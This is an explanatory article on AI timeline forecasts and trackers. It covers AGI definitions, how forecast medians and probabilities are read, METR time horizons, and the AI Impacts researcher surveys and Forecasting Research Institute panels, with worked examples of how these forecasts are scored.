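# AI timeline forecasts and the sources that track AI progress

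## What an AI timeline forecast states and how it can be checked

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability or have a certain effect on the world. Researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and members of the public all make such forecasts. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or transformative AI, roughly AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A complete forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, for example a 50% chance that AGI exists by the end of 2032. In conversation, people shorten this to "AGI in 2032", which omits the probability and doesn't make clear that the date is a deadline.

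A tracker is a repeated measurement of something that already exists, so it doesn't require a forecast. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. Epoch AI, a research institute, records how much computing goes into new models and how well they do on tests.

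Most forecasts now rely on trackers, a fairly recent development. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked for trends to extrapolate and found little of use. The most relevant work he knew of compared the processing power of computers with that of the brain. Ten years later, new data from a tracker can change a forecast within weeks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved up their dates for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's date went from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a new estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. When several forecasts rely on the same tracker, they can all share its errors.

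### The milestone

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI, and the proposed definitions differ greatly in how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The score excludes physical skills and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

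The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and a standing panel of AI experts, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. A well-educated adult would fall short of that standard in nearly every occupation. The question's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, require more than half of the panelists to agree that AGI exists.

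Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system with large gaps in its abilities can qualify. Karnofsky included both AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people and AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing one epoch-making technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make such advances "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, accepts the vagueness and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan sensibly for the cloud, even though they will never agree on exactly when they entered it. He thinks the period of ambiguity has already begun, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current models should count as AGI.

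The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by many years. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster is given two definitions of AGI. Under definition A, AGI is an AI that can do 90% of the tasks that office workers do at a computer. Under definition B, it is an AI that, with robots, can do every paid job more cheaply than a person. She expects A in 2031. For B, she adds four years for the remaining 10% of office tasks, eight for robots that can fit a boiler in an old house, and three for costs to fall below wages, which makes 2046. Her beliefs about AI are the same in both answers, but a newspaper could report her as an optimist or a skeptic depending on which definition it asked about.

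Real answers also change with the wording of the question, sometimes for no clear reason. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that AI researchers surveyed by the AI Impacts project expected the automation of all occupations to come far later than machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though occupations consist of tasks.

### Median, mode and interval

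At the start of 2027, another invented forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2060. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability she assigns to the period between those dates.

| Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 6.25 points |
| 2033–2060 | 40% | 1.4 points |
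| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

Her median is 2032, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. An interval is a range of dates with a stated probability of containing the event. For example, she gives a 65% chance that AGI arrives between 2029 and 2060. Forecasters often publish an 80% interval, which runs from the date by which they think the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which they think it has a 90% chance. Hers would run from 2027 or 2028 to 2060.

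The mode is the single most likely year. Unless the forecaster's probabilities vary erratically from year to year, her mode is 2027 or 2028, well before her median. Her distribution is right-skewed, with half of the probability in the first six years and the other half spread over decades, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late. She can therefore say that 2028 is the most likely year and also that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of it.

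People sometimes confuse these numbers. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published new dates, several newspapers compared its old mode with its new medians and so overstated the delay, according to the group's post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The post also lists the date a mathematical model produces when its makers set every input to its middle value. Readers can mistake this date for the median of many simulated runs, but the two can differ considerably. The ordinary average is an even worse summary. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that a forecast has no finite average date if it gives some probability to AGI never arriving.

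Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which he has since shortened, has the same shape as the invented forecaster's. He gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that "four years" is a bad summary of this forecast, because nearly everyone will take it to mean "between three and five years". He would rather a policymaker concluded that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. That conclusion leaves out information in the forecast, as Ord admits, but it would lead to better plans than a single year would.

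### Forecasts with a condition attached

An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including wars, bans and research dead ends. Many published dates are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true, but headlines tend to leave out the condition.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI, by the demanding definition above, would arrive before 2100. A separate question assumed that it would and asked when. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates the panel's forecast.

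Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Removing the no-slowdown condition therefore moves her median date from before the end of 2028 to after it. Conditions also make forecasts harder to check. If governments or companies do slow development, a forecast that assumed otherwise is void, and people will argue over whether the slowdown was "substantial".

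### Benchmarks, compute and doubling times

Trackers measure AI progress in a few common ways. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OSWorld, for example, consists of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about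 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researchers also find better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute accounts for this. If a new method reaches a given benchmark score with a third of the operations, each FLOP used with it counts as three. A company that adopts the method and also quadruples its training compute has raised its effective compute twelvefold. Effective compute is less certain than a count of operations because gains in efficiency have to be estimated.

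It is also hard to say how much effective compute a milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call the weaknesses of that method "huge", because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

Trackers usually report growth as a doubling time. To turn a doubling time in months into a yearly growth factor, divide 12 by it and raise 2 to that power:

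yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows 2³, or 8-fold, in a year, and one that doubles every 7 months grows 2^1.71, or about 3.3-fold. After two years the first has grown 64-fold and the second about 11-fold. A hundredfold increase takes a little over two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. This is why revising a doubling time by a month or two, as Kokotajlo did in April, can shift a forecast so much. These calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about whether it will.

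### Scoring

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Scores are more informative when averaged over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 90%, 70% and 20% to three events, and only the first two happen. Her scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.05. If the third event had also happened, her score for it would have been 0.64 and her average about 0.25, roughly what she would have got by answering 50% to every question.

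Calibration is a related test. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, about 30% of those she gives a 30% chance happen, and so on. If three in ten questions of some type resolve "yes", a person who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help identify which three. The Brier score penalizes this failure to distinguish between questions as well as poor calibration.

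These checks do not yet work for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its arrival is a single event, which is too few to measure calibration, and we learn little when early deadlines pass. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance of arriving by then will have a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.0625, and a skeptic who gave it 2% will have 0.0004. Both scores are good, and the gap is too small to show who forecasts better. The scores would differ widely only if AGI had arrived, in which case they would be 0.56 and 0.96.

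Older long-range forecasts offer limited help in judging AI timelines. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for a track record of forecasts spanning ten years or more and found that past forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored geopolitical judgments made in 1988 and 1997 over spans of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. The researchers picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success, but AI changes much faster.

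Readers therefore decide how far to trust a forecaster about 2040 by checking the same person's short-range predictions, such as next year's benchmark scores or company revenue. Most recent short-range predictions have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

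There is little evidence that people who forecast early dates for AGI have earned more trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's one-year forecasts. Their median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and far too low for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests why people who expect AGI later need not expect slower progress on benchmarks. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree mainly about how much a higher score brings AGI closer, which a question about next year's scores cannot test.

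## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions about the future of AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey drew 738 respondents and the 2023 survey 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports both. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

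Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013, asking several groups of AI specialists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by a year between 2040 and 2050.

### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who published at leading AI venues the year before. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 17% responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose email address it could find. Of the 20,066 addresses it found, 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people at those addresses responded.

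Adding venues could have changed the results by itself, so Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with the rest. The two groups' forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the "every task" milestone, differed by about three months.

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents. Portfolio also cites the survey's caveat that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The results therefore probably give too little weight to people who have seen unreleased models.

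### From three answers to one date

The timing questions come in two forms. Half of the respondents estimate how likely a milestone is to be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40, an error in an early survey that AI Impacts has kept for consistency. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%.

Either way, each person supplies three points, and each point pairs a date with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a curve with two adjustable parameters that starts at zero on the date of the survey and climbs toward 100%, steeply or with a long tail. Two parameters usually can't match three points exactly, so the curve only approximates what the person said. The researchers then average everyone's curves, year by year:

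average probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the probability, on the first respondent's curve, that the milestone arrives by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

In the 2023 survey, "a 50% chance by 2047" means that the average of the researchers' curves reaches 50% in 2047, not that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then. Suppose three researchers' curves give HLMI a 90%, a 55% and a 5% chance of arriving by 2050. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2050, even though two of the three think HLMI is more likely than not to arrive by then.

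The method limits the influence of extreme answers. If the third researcher decided that HLMI would never arrive, her 5% for 2050 would become zero and the average would fall only to about 48%. Some survey respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The exact number did not affect the results.

### Every task and every occupation

One of the survey's two milestones for machines that outdo people at everything is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

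Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents received the same instructions about juries and adoption.

In 2023, the 1,714 usable answers on HLMI gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 answers on FAOL gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. These are the 50% dates from all four surveys:

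| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these dates differ slightly elsewhere. AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and later revised its calculations. Grace and colleagues also give 2136 as the FAOL date from the 2016 survey.

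The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after that. All three revisions were toward earlier dates. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't revise in a predictable direction, so researchers may have been slow to adjust, though three revisions are too few to show it.

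The median respondent in 2023 thought AI was unlikely to become vastly better than people at every profession soon after HLMI, giving it a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. Asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent thought it was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

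The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They point to two differences in how the survey presents the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science. And before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name an occupation they think will be among the last automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may well lead them to give later dates for full automation.

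In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations from their experience testing the questions. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The first of these seems the most promising, because it would mean that many people answer an easier question than the one about HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the definition covers all tasks, not just most of them or the intellectual ones. Other answers in the same survey fit badly with a literal reading of that definition. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem by 2050, three years after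 the equivalent date for machines doing every task. Their forecasts for the automation of surgeons and AI researchers were also later than those for HLMI. Different random groups answered these questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the combined forecasts can't all be right.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third, rougher way. They asked researchers how far their own field had come toward human-level performance since they joined it, then assumed progress would continue at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, though it is unclear how many fields must reach human level before machines can do everything.

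The 2024 survey still could not explain why the gap was so large, but suggested that the differing definitions and wording might account for part of it. A headline that gives only the HLMI date omits a date from the same survey that is half a century later.

### Forecasts for single tasks

Neither milestone can be checked yet, but the surveys also ask about narrower ones. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, so a public demonstration shows that the task was feasible somewhat earlier.

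The table lists six tasks that AI has since done or is claimed to have done. Each forecast is the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task. "By 2033" means that the 2023 respondents expected AI to do the task within ten years.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Write a high-grade high school history essay | 2026 | By 2033 | 2023 |
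| Find and patch a security flaw in popular open-source software | Not asked | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2045 | 2026 (claimed) |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 (claimed) |

The last column involves judgment, because no one officially decides when a task has been reached. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex model could write short Python functions from descriptions. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the US history exam that American high school students take for college credit. In August 2025, finalists' systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found and patched real flaws in open-source software without human help. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported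 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam math exam, on which the best human score was 90.

The last two entries are less secure. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6. An announcement is weaker evidence than acceptance by mathematicians. The survey also has strict criteria, requiring the AI to solve the unsolved problem without further human input and to produce publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", including choosing what to prove. Still, the 2023 respondents put these tasks 22 and 27 years away. Even if the 2026 claims fail and valid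 ones take another five years, the forecasts will have been more than a decade too late.

Every forecast in the table that can be compared with an actual date was too late. But the table lists only tasks that AI has already done, so it leaves out several whose forecast date passed without success. In 2016, respondents expected AI to beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, and a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. In the 2023 survey, respondents still placed both in the future. The forecast for automating truck driving moved from 2027 to around 2035. Of the 18 task forecasts from 2016 that Grace and colleagues compared with the later surveys, 15 had moved to later dates.

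Researchers were therefore too optimistic about robots and some games, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. Their 2016 forecasts for essays and simple code were off by only about three years. The mathematics results suggest that 2042 is too late a date for HLMI if the last obstacle is difficult reasoning, but the record gives no reason to expect an earlier date if the last obstacle is physical work.

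### Framing, non-response and forecasting skill

In the 2023 survey, forecasts for HLMI depended on how the question was asked. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Fixed years also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022, possibly because people take a list ending in 40 or 50 years as a sign that such long waits are normal.

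Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so they give both equal weight. The published forecast of 2047 combines two answers that differ by more than most of the revisions from one survey to the next. This difference affects comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts uses both forms in every survey. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

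Another common objection is that 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and those who did may hold unusual views. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. Large surveys usually get low response rates, and an analysis of 199 surveys suggests that one sent to more than 20,000 people would get about 10%. AI Impacts offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes, after a pilot in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with a cause. Of those who started the questionnaire, 95% finished it.

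The researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most such traits had no significant link to the date people gave for HLMI, but region did. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and were less likely to respond, so full participation would probably have produced an earlier date.

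These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but they have gaps. Grace's strongest evidence is about a different part of the survey, on the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The median answer there was 5% even among people who had hardly thought about the subject, so activists can't have produced it. She offers no equivalent check for the HLMI date. The comparison with non-respondents dates from 2023, and the response rate has since fallen by a third. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why through a link. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down.

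Grace and colleagues largely concede that their respondents may lack forecasting skill, since they are experts in AI, not in prediction, and experts in many fields have forecast poorly. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Some struggled with the format, and Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people who said that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's include superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, alongside the experts.

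Grace defends the surveys by arguing that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than an unstated assumption. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, which is true when the errors cancel out. The errors in the mathematics forecasts did not cancel out, and asking more researchers would not have helped.

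## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and expert panel

AI Impacts relies on AI researchers, most of whom have never had their forecasts scored. The Forecasting Research Institute questions both experts and superforecasters, people who ranked among the most accurate in large forecasting contests. The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament on world events that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s. Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, became a superforecaster in 2014 by finishing near the top of that tournament. He reports that superforecasters consistently beat both a control group and intelligence analysts, though he also forecasts for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

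In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). That is a large advantage, but 300 days is short compared with the decades that many AGI forecasts cover.

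### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who did well on short-range questions also agreed about the long-range risks.

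The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers once more. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some questions ran to 2100, too far off to award prizes for accuracy, so on long-range questions the institute also rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

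The organizers hoped the two groups' estimates would converge, but on most risks they did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction, and neither group moved far from its initial estimates after months of argument.

One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. These are the median answers:

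| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, and the last row is based on five people's answers. The groups disagreed most about AGI by 2050, which the experts considered more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did.

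### How the AI questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Three of the questions asked how well AI would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for high school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

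The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
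| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also considered each result unlikely. Forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% for the Olympiad gold get very poor Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better).

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts' lead on AI may reflect optimism about new technology in general rather than a better understanding of their subject. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow. For 2024, the median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

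As individuals, the members of both groups did no better than two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first algorithm but not the second. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions favored the algorithms because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who departs from the trend in a short-range forecast should have a good reason.

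The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust, but it found no significant link between people's accuracy and how large they thought the long-term risks were. The Bostrom question will be one of the next to resolve, in 2030.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025 and puts new questions to its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced it, lists computer scientists, economists, technologists, industry leaders and policy researchers among the panel's members. At its launch the panel also had 60 superforecasters and a comparison group of 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been unusually engaged participants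 in earlier studies. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

For most questions, the institute publishes the median answer of each group. AI Impacts uses averages instead, which can give a different result. For answers of 90%, 55% and 5%, the average is 50% but the median is 55%.

Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether individuals have changed their minds. In its first survey and again in April and May 2026, it asked the panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50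 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half in nine months.

One early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The institute at first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the three scenarios. It revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. The blogger titotal analyzed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

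For example, a panelist might think rapid progress has a 30% chance and expect nearly everyone to recognize whichever scenario occurs. The most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid" would then be close to zero, because rapid progress probably won't happen. If she answered "2%" on that basis, a reader who treated her answer as a probability would think she had almost ruled out rapid progress.

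### From 2050 to a 40% chance

The panel's AGI forecasts come from its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question used the institute's strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI helps workers improve. A footnote in the institute's post on the results gives a different definition, the first commercial system to exceed "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

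The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's median year for it is 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but with a median year of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050. The two questions define AGI differently and different people answered them, but superforecasters as a group seem to have become much less skeptical.

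Multiplying the medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not be the person with the median answer to the other. Take three hypothetical panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median panelist's actual forecast is 47.5%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, as they would if those most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expected it soonest. That pattern is plausible, so 40% is probably close.

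The question again depends on what panelists will say, but it avoids the earlier error because it asks for the probability of a yes-or-no event. However, the institute planned the panel to last three years, so nobody will hold the vote meant to settle a forecast for 2050 unless the panel continues for much longer.

Many panelists also seem to expect AI to change society enormously before it meets this definition of AGI. On Silver's scale, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or higher by 2040, making it at least as important as agriculture. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but 2050 is still not necessarily the panel's answer for when AI will become transformative.

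### Short-range forecasts

The eighth survey also asked about METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, the longest of which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. That was already close to all three median forecasts for the end of the year.

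The experts' forecast amounted to a doubling time of about seven months from the day the survey opened. By then, Kokotajlo had cut his own estimate to four months. Experts also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the doubling time were seven months from the May result onward, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. So the experts either expected progress to slow sharply or doubted the trend they were shown. The May result makes the superforecasters' date look more plausible than the experts', though it is only one measurement of one model.

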